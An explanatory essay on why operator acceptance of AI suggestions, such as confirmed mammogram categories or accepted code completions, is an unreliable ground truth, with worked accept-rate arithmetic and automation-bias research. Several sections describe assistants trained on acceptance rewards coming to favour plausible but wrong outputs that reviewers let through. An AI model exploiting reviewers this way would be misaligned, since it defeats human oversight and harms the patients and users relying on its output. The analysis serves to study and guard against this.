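# When Operator Acceptance Becomes Ground Truth for Evaluating AI Assistants

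## How an accepted suggestion comes to be counted as correct

Many AI assistants suggest something, such as a line of code, a reply to an email or a reading of a scan, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. Organisations that use these assistants often count these decisions, which the software can log with no extra work, and use the counts to measure how good the assistant is. Some developers also train the assistant on the decisions. Both practices assume that people accept suggestions because they are right. People often do, but they also accept wrong suggestions, for reasons that researchers first described in aviation and later in medicine, and each accepted error is then counted as a success.

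Suppose a radiologist is reading screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) with a program that suggests a category for each one from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard scale from 0 to 6. *VinDr-Mammo*, a paper describing a large set of mammograms, lists 2 as benign and 4 as suspicious. A category is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) points out, but doctors rely on it to decide what to do next. The program suggests 2 for an image that should be a 4. The radiologist sees nothing to object to and confirms the 2, so the patient goes back to routine screening when she should have gone for further tests.

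The case is made up, but radiologists do make this mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

### Where the click goes

The confirmed 2 can end up on a dashboard. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry, Assess-AI, which monitors AI programs that hospitals already use for tasks such as finding bleeding in the brain or clots in the lungs. The registry collects the program's result for each scan and the text of the radiologist's report. A language model then extracts the radiologist's finding from the report, such as whether there was a bleed. If the finding matches the program's result, the case counts as concordant. *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (Stjepanovic,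 2025) describes a chart that marks the hospital's concordance rate with a green star beside the national rate. If the chart included mammography, the wrong 2 would raise the hospital's rate.

ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the findings extracted from the radiologist's report "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred them and no radiologist annotated them. The radiologist may also have seen the program's answer before writing the report, which seems at least as serious a problem. The user guide sensibly proposes that a hospital investigate when discordant cases increase, but this will miss errors the radiologist has adopted, because those cases are counted as concordant.

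Hospitals have practical reasons for working this way. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that comparing AI results with radiology reports was fairly common because it is relatively simple. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) adds that routine practice often has no established answer to compare with. Software companies have dashboards too. GitHub's *Copilot metrics is now generally available* (2026) announced one for Copilot, an assistant that proposes code as a programmer types. GitHub tells managers that a high acceptance rate shows that the proposals are "relevant and useful".

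The confirmed 2 also goes into the patient's record, where it can become a label for training or testing a new model. Old readings give researchers labelled images with little extra work. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* used breast density assessments that 57 readers had made during routine work, on images from 2013 to 2020. *Benign Share Benefit to Malignant* (2026) drew on the same archive, at Emory University in Atlanta, to train a model that sorts mammograms into BI-RADS categories. A category that a radiologist confirms today goes into the same kind of field as one that a radiologist worked out alone. Unless the hospital also stores the program's suggestion and whether the radiologist had seen it, nobody can tell the two apart afterwards. Anyone who tests a new model against such an archive will count an answer of 4 for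 this patient as an error.

Finally, a developer can turn the click into a reward. In reinforcement learning, developers score each of a model's actions and adjust the model to earn higher scores. Code editors already do this with acceptances. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, and write of a low accept rate that "it means we're showing too many incorrect suggestions". The evidence behind the reward can be very weak. In the coding experiment in RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, pressing Tab counts as acceptance, while making any other edit or not pressing Tab for ten seconds counts as rejection, even if the programmer has only stepped away. If a mammography program were trained this way, the wrong 2 would earn the full reward, and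 the program would become a little more likely to suggest 2 for similar images.

### Terms

The radiologist in this example is an *operator*, the person who sees an assistant's suggestion and accepts, edits or rejects it. Pilots, programmers and annotators (people who label data) can also be operators. A *suggestion* is anything the assistant presents to the operator for a decision. Four rates describe what happens to suggestions.

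| Term | Written | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept rate | A | share of all suggestions shown that operators accept |
| Error rate | e | share of all suggestions shown that are in fact wrong |
| Right-acceptance rate | a | share of the correct suggestions that operators accept |
| Wrong-acceptance rate | b | share of the wrong suggestions that operators accept |

A log of clicks gives A directly. For the other three, someone has to find out which suggestions were wrong.

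*Ground truth* is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they score or train a system. Moore and Toumpanakis, in *Ground truth*, define it as data "assumed to be correct", and note that in radiology it sometimes rests on pathology or laboratory results and sometimes on the opinion of experienced radiologists. The term *independent outcome* is narrower and means a finding about what was correct, reached without the assistant's suggestion influencing it. A second radiologist who reads the mammogram without seeing the suggestion can supply one for the category. A biopsy can supply one for a related question, whether there is cancer. But wrongly assigning category 2 makes a biopsy less likely, so biopsy evidence tends to be missing for just those errors that the operator let through.

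The ground truth used to evaluate an assistant can explicitly include the assistant's own output. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a 2025 commentary on a test of commercial software for X-rays of dogs and cats, called the test circular because it took the majority opinion as the right answer and counted the software's own output as one of the votes. When a radiologist confirms the software's suggestion and that confirmation is used as ground truth, the software also contributes to the answer, but its contribution isn't recorded.

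### What a click can mean

An accept button records only that a user said yes, and users can mean different things by it. A radiologist may click it because she has studied the image and agrees with the suggested category. Her belief may be wrong, but it is at least a belief about whether the suggestion is correct.

An operator may instead accept a suggestion because it is useful, without having judged whether it is correct. A programmer might accept a block of code because it contains a function name she had forgotten, and have no view yet on the rest. Similarly, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave reasons for changing a category after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, sometimes they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement,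 and sometimes the reason was unclear. Trainees who had overlooked a finding went back to the image, while those who trusted the AI more may have relied on its output instead, but the new category is recorded the same way in both cases.

Writers often accept a suggestion because it is good enough to edit. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI, describes participants who treated suggestions as template text to modify later, which appeared to lower their threshold for accepting. Programmers do this too, so in *The road to better completions*, GitHub counts only the accepted characters that a programmer keeps, which excludes text that is "temporarily accepted and deleted later".

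Users may also accept a suggestion only to move on. Accepting can be the easiest option, as it seems to have been for some participants in *Reactive Writers*. It can also please a manager. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article on acceptance rate as a measure of coding assistants, reports that some engineering leaders set targets for AI use, occasionally for the acceptance rate itself, and warns that developers might accept suggestions just to keep the figure high. Most commercial writing tools let users accept a whole batch of suggestions at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), so one click can log a dozen acceptances of suggestions the writer has not read.

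Rejections are no easier to interpret. Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog told LeadDev that acceptance rate misses suggestions that help a developer think through a problem but never enter the code. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants and an AI labelled the same material and often disagreed. The paper says that disagreement alone does not show whether the AI was wrong, the prompt was a poor match for the task, or the participants simply judged differently, and the study had no independent ground truth to determine which.

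### Why people accept wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it more loosely as over-reliance on an automated system, and notes that in severe cases users favour the system's recommendation even with contradictory evidence in front of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), users may overlook cues that something is wrong, or may notice them and assume that the machine is right. The report also identifies a general human preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias.

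A tired operator may accept a suggestion without having much faith in the machine. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests, so that someone who reads the first request of the afternoon only glances at the fortieth. Kahn and colleagues list fatigue and extreme stress among the circumstances that affect how much people rely on a system. Mammogram screening is prone to this problem because one image follows another and most show no cancer. Dratsch told RSNA that the "repetitive and highly standardized nature" of screening is a reason to worry about automation bias there, so fatigue and automation bias probably overlap in practice.

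*Plausibility* is how correct a suggestion looks to the operator, whether or not it is. Even an alert operator who distrusts the program will accept a wrong answer if nothing about it looks wrong. Participants in *Reactive Writers* often accepted suggestions because the prose was credible and well formed, and praised the sentences regardless of the opinion in them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language may make automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it covers had not tested this directly. Operators catch the errors that look like errors, so the wrong suggestions they accept tend to be convincing.

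These causes have different remedies. Shorter sessions may help a tired radiologist but do little for one who believes the program detects more than she does. Some coding errors can only be found by running the code, however rested or skeptical the programmer is.

The resulting errors come in two forms. A *commission error* is doing something wrong because the system advised it. The radiologist who confirms the 2 commits one because she follows the program's explicit advice, even though the result is that nobody orders more tests. An *omission error* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. If the program's job were to mark suspicious areas and it missed a tumour, a radiologist who passed over the tumour because it was unmarked would commit an omission error. Accept rates are an especially poor measure of omission errors, because when the program shows nothing, there is no suggestion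 to accept and the miss is never counted.

*Complacency* is the habit of checking an automated system too rarely because it has usually been right. People often use the word to mean automation bias, but a complacent operator may go for months without making an error of either form if the system makes none. Her accept rate over those months would look the same as a careful colleague's.

Operators also make the opposite error and reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiological societies, calls this tendency "algorithmic aversion". *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people correcting machine-made labels, uses "overcorrection" for changing a correct label and "undercorrection" for leaving a wrong one. In the terms above, overcorrection lowers a and undercorrection raises b. Teaching operators to be suspicious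 of everything would reduce undercorrection but increase overcorrection, and the accept rate would fall without showing which had changed more.

### When acceptance is the right target

Acceptance can still be a fair training target, depending on what would make a suggestion bad. If a writer prefers one of two endings for a thank-you letter, there is no further fact about which ending was correct, so a developer who trains on that preference is training on the outcome itself. Acceptance is nearly as good a target when a phone keyboard offers to complete a word the user already has in mind. The completion can be right or wrong, but the user knows the intended word before the suggestion appears and can compare the two at a glance.

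Writers are the authority on what they like, but accepting a suggestion doesn't always show what that is. Some participants in *Reactive Writers* accepted sentences they would not have written themselves, or points that had not occurred to them, so the suggestion may have helped to form the preference. Writers may also accept a suggestion only because they want to move on. Asking them again the next day, or checking what stayed in the final draft, would show their preferences more reliably.

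Nobody has that kind of authority over a diagnosis. A radiologist's confirmation doesn't change whether a lump is malignant, and a user's acceptance doesn't change whether a program computed the right tax bill. When an assistant asks permission to delete a folder of temporary files and the user agrees, the folder may still hold the only copy of someone's thesis. In such cases acceptance is a proxy for a fact that the operator may have got wrong, and how good a proxy it is depends on how often operators catch errors.

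Many products mix the two kinds of target. GitHub tests its completion models by inserting suggestions into existing projects and measuring how often the result builds and passes its tests, as evidence of correctness. It also has developers try the models and report on readability, trust and "taste", because code can pass its tests and still not be what developers want. A single suggestion can involve both kinds of target. The programmer is largely free to choose a function's name, but its calculation has to be right. When the programmer presses Tab, the log records one acceptance for both.

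## What an accept rate measures, worked out in numbers

Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 of them are wrong, so its error rate is e = 10%. Operators accept a = 90% of the correct suggestions and b = 30% of the wrong ones. They therefore accept 810 correct suggestions and 30 wrong ones, 840 in all, and the dashboard shows an accept rate of 84% without showing how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

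The same sum works for any assistant. A share 1 − e of its suggestions are correct, and operators accept a fraction a of those. A share e are wrong, and operators accept a fraction b of those. Adding the two gives the accept rate:

A = a(1 − e) + b·e

### One number, three unknowns

The log gives A, but the three quantities on the right-hand side are unknown. An accept rate of 84% fits the assistant just described. It also fits an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time, if operators accept 90% of its correct suggestions and 70% of its wrong ones. It fits a perfect assistant whose operators reject 16% of its suggestions, and one that is wrong half the time whose operators accept 84% of everything without looking. If a and b are unknown, an accept rate of 84% is compatible with every error rate from 0 to 100%.

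Rearranging the formula shows how errors affect the accept rate:

A = a − (a − b)·e

How much the error rate e affects the accept rate A depends on the gap a − b, which is how much more often operators accept correct suggestions than wrong ones. If the gap is 60 percentage points, raising e by 10 points lowers A by 6. If the gap is 10 points, the same rise in errors lowers A by only 1 point, which is easy to mistake for noise. If operators accept correct and wrong suggestions equally often, the gap is zero and A equals a whatever the error rate is, so the accept rate carries no information about errors.

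Real gaps can be small. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Berger and colleagues borrow two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. In the notation used here they are:

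d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½[z(a) + z(b)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the second, c, measures their reluctance to accept advice, whatever its quality. The accept rate depends on both, so a manager who sees it rise can't tell whether operators have become better judges or just more willing to accept advice.

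The accept rate can even fall when people become better judges. In the *Think Before You Accept* experiment, students received eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of their own writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to write a reason for each decision accepted 86% and 41%. Since half the suggestions were flawed, the overall accept rate was 73% for the first group and 63.5% for the second. Choosing between the two designs by accept rate would therefore favor dropping the requirement to write reasons, even though the students who had to write them made better decisions.

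Decision quality can also vary widely when the accept rate and the assistant's accuracy are both fixed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of ten yes-or-no decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person follows it seven times, an accept rate of 70%. All ten decisions are right if the person follows the seven correct recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, but only four are right if the person follows all three wrong recommendations and four of the correct ones.

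### How the worse assistant can win

Under the formula, an assistant that makes more errors can have a higher accept rate. In a hypothetical example, two assistants each make 1,000 suggestions, and operators accept 90% of the correct ones from each.

| | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions | 100 (e = 10%) | 200 (e = 20%) |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 810 of 900 (a = 90%) | 720 of 800 (a = 90%) |
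| Wrong suggestions accepted | 30 of 100 (b = 30%) | 160 of 200 (b = 80%) |
| All suggestions accepted | 840 (A = 84%) | 880 (A = 88%) |

Assistant 2 makes twice as many errors, yet its accept rate is four points higher because its errors are more plausible. Assistant 1 might produce code that visibly refers to a variable that doesn't exist, while Assistant 2 produces a tidy function that leaves the last day of the month out of a total. Assistant 2 would still come out ahead if its b were lower than 80%, as long as it was above 60%.

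Using Assistant 2 puts more than five times as many errors into the finished work as using Assistant 1, 160 against 30. The obvious fix is to make its errors as easy to spot as Assistant 1's, but bringing b down to 30% this way would lower its accept rate from 88% to 78%.

### The errors among accepted suggestions

People who reuse accepted suggestions, for instance as training labels, need to know what share of them are wrong. Of all suggestions shown, a fraction A are accepted and a fraction b·e are both wrong and accepted, so the share is b·e/A. This is 3.6% for Assistant 1 and 18% for Assistant 2.

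A very high accept rate doesn't make this share negligible. With e = 10%, a = 95% and b = 70%, the accept rate is 92.5%, and about 7.6% of the accepted suggestions are wrong. Human review has reduced the share of errors from 10% to 7.6%, a much smaller reduction than most people would expect. When a equals b, the share stays at e, so review hasn't reduced it at all.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, measured this share in four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The clinicians recorded a decision on each case, saw an AI's answer, and then recorded a final decision. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare how often the clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's answers and how the AI affected their accuracy. They expressed the effect on accuracy as an odds ratio, the odds of a correct decision with the AI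 divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no effect and 2 means the odds doubled.

| Study | Final decisions agreeing with the AI | Agreements that were wrong | Decisions changed after seeing the AI | Effect on odds of being correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 71% | 9% | 6% | 1.06 |
| Spine X-ray | 72% | 4% | 24% | 2.00 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 79% | 27% | 10% | 1.61 |
| Endoscopy | 81% | 11% | 8% | 1.21 |

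Readers agreed with the AI at almost the same rate in the MRI and X-ray studies, but the AI made hardly any difference in the MRI study and doubled the odds of a correct decision in the X-ray study. The MRI radiologists were already right 79% of the time on their own, about as often as the AI, and they rarely changed their minds. Most of their agreement with the AI existed before they saw its answer. The doubling is a rough figure because the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists, who read twelve images each.

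The ECG and endoscopy studies also had similar agreement, but more than a quarter of the ECG agreements were wrong, partly because the simulated ECG assistant made more errors (30% against 20%). The clinicians differed too. With these error rates, the formula gives a b of roughly 71% in the ECG study and 45% in the endoscopy study. The two groups would have seemed about equally well served if judged by agreement alone.

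### Ways to raise the rate without making fewer errors

The easiest way to raise an accept rate is to show fewer suggestions. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) uses 66,329 records of programmers working with an assistant to study which suggestions they accept, so that a tool can remove the ones they would probably reject. This benefits programmers by sparing them some interruptions. But suppose Assistant 2 hides 100 of the 120 suggestions operators would have rejected, and that 80 of the hidden suggestions were correct and 20 were wrong. It now shows 900 suggestions, and operators accept the same 880 as before. The accept rate rises from 88% to nearly 98%, but 20% of the suggestions shown are still wrong.

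Something like this may account for part of the progress GitHub reports for Copilot's next-edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code. A May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions than the version before it and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. A November release showed 24.5% fewer, with acceptance up 26.5%. If these are relative changes, programmers accepted about the same number of suggestions after the May release and 4 or 5% fewer after the November one. GitHub had also improved the models, and programmers had complained of too many suggestions, so both releases may well have been better products. An April release is stronger evidence of a better model, because it showed more suggestions and programmers still accepted a larger share of them.

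Shorter suggestions can also raise the accept rate. If an assistant offers a ten-line function with a mistake in line seven, a careful programmer rejects it, and the log shows zero acceptances out of one suggestion. If the assistant offers the same function line by line, the programmer can accept nine of the ten suggestions. GitHub has acknowledged that focusing on acceptance rates can favour short, simple suggestions.

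The accept rate also depends on who is still using the assistant. Suppose half of a company's 100 users accept 95% of suggestions and the other half, who are more sceptical, accept 75%. If everyone sees the same number of suggestions, the company's accept rate is 85%. If 25 of the sceptics then switch the assistant off, the rate rises to 88%, although the assistant hasn't changed and the company has lost some of the people most likely to catch the assistant's errors. Campagner and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their small X-ray study. The less confident orthopaedists agreed with the AI more often than their confident colleagues, and about one in ten of their agreements were wrong, compared with fewer than one in twenty for the confident group.

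Finally, the same people may come to trust the assistant more. Suppose operators of Assistant 1 become more willing to accept everything, so that a rises from 90% to 96% and b from 30% to 49%. Their ability to tell correct output from incorrect has not changed, since d′ stays at about 1.8, but the accept rate rises from 84% to 91%. If the error rate also rose from 10% to 15%, the accept rate would still reach 89%. The dashboard would show an improvement even though the assistant had got worse and its operators were accepting more than twice as many errors.

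### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers met a version of this problem long before AI assistants. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available evidence of who has the disease. Sometimes the test result is itself part of that evidence. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, call this *incorporation bias* and explain that it makes a test look more accurate than it is. One of their examples is a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans.

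An operator's acceptance is a reference standard of the same kind. If a hospital scores an assistant against the final decisions of radiologists who saw its suggestions, the assistant's measured accuracy is A, while its true accuracy is 1 − e. Subtracting one from the other gives the size of the mistake:

A − (1 − e) = b·e − (1 − a)(1 − e)

The right-hand side is the share of suggestions that were wrong and accepted, minus the share that were correct and rejected. Assistant 2 has an accept rate of 88% but a true accuracy of 80%. Assistant 1 has an accept rate of 84% but a true accuracy of 90%, because its operators reject more correct suggestions than they accept wrong ones. An accept rate can therefore understate or overstate accuracy, and it is more likely to overstate it as operators become more trusting.

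The influence can be less direct than clicking "accept". Pavlou and colleagues also describe *diagnostic review bias*, in which knowing a test's result affects how someone reads the reference evidence. For example, a positive result may make a doctor search a second scan more carefully for disease. The radiologists' reports in the ACR's registry are open to the same bias.

Adding a second reviewer doesn't help much if both reviewers see the suggestion. Take the assistant with e = 10% and b = 70%, and suppose the same errors fool both reviewers. Out of 100 wrong suggestions, both accept the same 70 and reject the same 30. They agree on all 100 but are both wrong on 70, so their agreement isn't evidence that the labels are accurate.

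Hiding the suggestion from reviewers removes this influence, but people and machines can still make the same mistakes. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong in about 23% of cases, and in nearly half of these the person had made the same mistake before seeing its answer. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) describes how this happens in dentistry. It reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image that the AI had received. The review found no sign that the readers had used the AI's output, so this is not strictly incorporation bias. But neither the reader nor the AI can see a lesion that the image doesn't show, and in a study of human cadavers a single digital X-ray revealed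 only 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed.

One commercial dental system detected 92.3% of lesions when the reference was two people's reading of the same X-rays. It detected 47.9% in another study, where the reference came from specialists who read three-dimensional scans without seeing the X-rays. Alkhattab and Bokhary warn that the studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the choice of reference.

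### When the accept rate does track errors

Most people who watch an accept rate want to know whether the assistant is getting better or worse, and don't need the exact error rate. The accept rate can work well for this, provided that a and b are stable and far apart. Suppose a stays at 95% and b at 15%. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the accept rate falls from 87% to 83%. With a and b fixed, any change in e moves A in the opposite direction, by the change in e multiplied by the gap between a and b. With tens of thousands of suggestions a day, a company would see the drop almost at once, and far more cheaply than by having experts check samples.

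The defence is stronger still for an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old or new version of an assistant during the same week. The two groups should be about equally sceptical, and there is little time for trust to grow. Diagnostic research offers some support too. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* compared two tests against the same imperfect reference standard, and the estimated difference between them was often only slightly off. It was badly off only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference standard's and the other's were not.

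That exception describes Assistant 2, whose errors operators mostly endorse. Random assignment balances the users but doesn't make the two versions' errors equally plausible, and b depends on both the users and the plausibility of the errors. A new language model may well make fewer errors than the old one and also write more convincingly when it is wrong, and an A/B test of accept rates cannot separate these effects.

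Stability over time is also a demanding condition, especially for a. When most suggestions are correct, a small change in how readily operators accept correct ones can move the accept rate more than a change in the error rate does. In the example with a at 95% and b at 15%, halving the error rate from 10% to 5% would raise the accept rate by four points. If the error rate had stayed at 10% while a rose from 90% to 95%, perhaps because the assistant had learned the company's preferred formatting, the accept rate would have risen by four and a half points.

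A change in e is also likely to change a and b. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate automation and too little on unreliable automation. The accept rate could still rise as an assistant improved, since its suggestions would be better and operators would trust it more, but a higher rate would not reliably mean that fewer errors got through. If Assistant 1 halved its error rate to 5% and its operators relaxed so much that b rose from 30% to 80%, they would accept 40 wrong suggestions in every thousand suggestions made, up from 30.

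Anyone relying on the defence therefore has to measure a and b by sampling both accepted and rejected suggestions and obtaining an independent outcome for each. A sample of accepted suggestions alone would give the share of them that are wrong, but not a or b. With both rates, one can solve the formula for e, though the answer becomes very uncertain as the gap between a and b narrows.

Because the defence is a claim about stability, the company would have to repeat the measurement after each new model, since the errors may have become more plausible, and periodically in between, since the operators may have become less careful. It should also check whether new and experienced users differ. The rate b is the hardest to estimate, because a good assistant makes few errors. In a random sample of 1,000 suggestions with an error rate of 10%, only about 100 are wrong, and an estimate of 30% for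 b would have a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points.

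## Experiments in cockpits and monitoring tasks

The wrong-acceptance rate is much easier to measure in a simulator than in a real workplace. Aviation researchers program the simulated aircraft, so they know its true state and can make the automated aid fail as often as they need. Then they count how many participants accept its errors. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that sometimes inserts a weapon into the X-ray images.

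To test for omission errors, experimenters keep the aid silent during a real problem. To test for commission errors, they have it report a problem that doesn't exist or recommend the wrong response. In both cases the correct information has to be somewhere on the participant's screen, because otherwise an error would only show that the task was impossible.

### Professional pilots

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported a simulator test of 25 commercial pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation failed several times without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly. The displays showed the failures, but the pilots missed about 55% of them.

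The pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. The other engine indicators were normal, so a pilot who compared them with the message had good reason to doubt it. All the pilots, who were experienced professionals, shut the engine down, so the wrong-acceptance rate b for this one message was 100%.

Afterwards, many pilots remembered signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Asking operators later what evidence they relied on is therefore an unreliable way to check a doubtful acceptance, since a pilot who sincerely recalls a warning light that never came on will make a bad acceptance look well founded. By contrast, the students in *Think Before You Accept* wrote down their reasons while they could still change their minds.

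Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Because every pilot had the automation, the study could not show how many of the silent failures they would have missed without it.

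### Students with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in 1999 with 80 students. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to stay on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

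Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
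| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 41% and students without it missed 3%. Both groups had the same gauges and map, and neither got a prompt, so the aid must have made the first group less watchful. Students with the aid still did better overall because it was right so often, and an employer could reasonably keep it for that reason. But for the events on which the aid failed, the students without it would have been a far better source of correct answers.

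Based on these averages, a log would have recorded an accept rate of 92.5%, since the students' responses matched about 87 of the aid's 94 instructions. Their responses matched 94% of the 88 right instructions (the right-acceptance rate) and 65% of the 6 wrong ones (the wrong-acceptance rate).

The students later estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. They had followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions despite underrating it, so a survey of their trust in the aid would have been misleading about how carefully they checked it.

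### Time on task and competing tasks

One explanation is that people are bad at watching for rare events. Buckley and colleagues (2016) trace the *vigilance decrement*, the decline in detection as a person keeps watching, to work that Mackworth published in 1948. The two competing theories of this decline are that watching uses up a limited mental resource and that the task is so dull that the mind wanders.

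As computers took over more of the flying, the Flight Safety Foundation (1989) called monitoring very reliable flight computers a "classic vigilance task" and linked the limits of human monitoring to accidents and near accidents, particularly when crews were tired. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary on existing research with no new data, Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) go further and argue that nobody can sustain attention without interruption. If they are right, even a diligent reviewer with a long queue will approve some AI suggestions without really paying attention to them.

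Time on task can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. In the main condition, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with variable automation.

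When monitoring was the only task, participants detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Boredom should have hurt their detection there too, if half an hour is long enough for it to set in. The decline seems to require both a competing task and automation that behaves predictably. The automation may not have to be good, since the constant-reliability group included people whose automation was consistently poor.

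Testing reviewers before relying on their approvals may overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work. A reviewer with nothing else to do during the test may catch nearly every error, then miss many when they also have other tasks, such as answering email.

### An account based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed findings like these in a 2010 paper, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both come from how people divide their attention. A busy operator has to neglect something, so she neglects the task that the automation seems to be handling. As long as the automation works, this neglect does no harm, and she has less and less reason to check it. If it then fails silently, she makes an omission error because she isn't watching.

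An operator can make a commission error by following a wrong instruction without looking at the evidence against it, or by looking at the evidence without taking it in. Because of the second possibility, a record of which screens she opened, or even of where her eyes rested, doesn't prove that she checked.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the research supported the view that people accept wrong advice because of how they divide their attention when busy, rather than out of ignorance. They found the effects in experts as well as beginners, and found that neither simple practice nor instructions could be relied on to remove them, as the attention explanation predicts. If ignorance were the cause, experience or a firm instruction to check should have removed them.

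Another experiment in Skitka's report tested how the experimenters' briefing affected 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same simulation. Students who were told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions out of six. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A third group, who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, followed 2.59.

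The experimenters tried adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages and adding a second crew member, but nothing they tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

Most of this fits the attention account, but explaining the errors did cut commission errors by about a third. Perhaps people remember the lesson when they see a wrong instruction but not when the system is silent. Students who had the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. A company that puts a reminder to check carefully on its approval screen therefore shouldn't assume that the reminder makes its approvals reliable labels.

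### When not checking is sensible

Moray and Inagaki objected to this line of research in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A pilot who is looking at one gauge isn't looking at the others. If a system rarely fails, checking it rarely may be the best use of limited attention, and even an ideal monitor will then miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have checked, then show that she checked less often than that.

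Simple arithmetic shows that they have a point. Suppose that checking a suggestion takes one minute and always reveals any error, and that an error that slips through takes ten minutes to repair. If 5% of suggestions are wrong, each check takes a minute but saves only half a minute of repairs on average. The operator is better off accepting everything unless the error rate is above 10%.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes a way to set the missing standard. It assigns penalties to the ways people can divide their attention in a simulated flight with one automated task, then calculates the best strategy, which was the same however reliable the automation was. Applied to data from earlier research, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently. This supports the charge of complacency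 for that task, but the result depends on the penalties used. In the one-minute example, unlike in this model, the right amount of checking depends heavily on the error rate.

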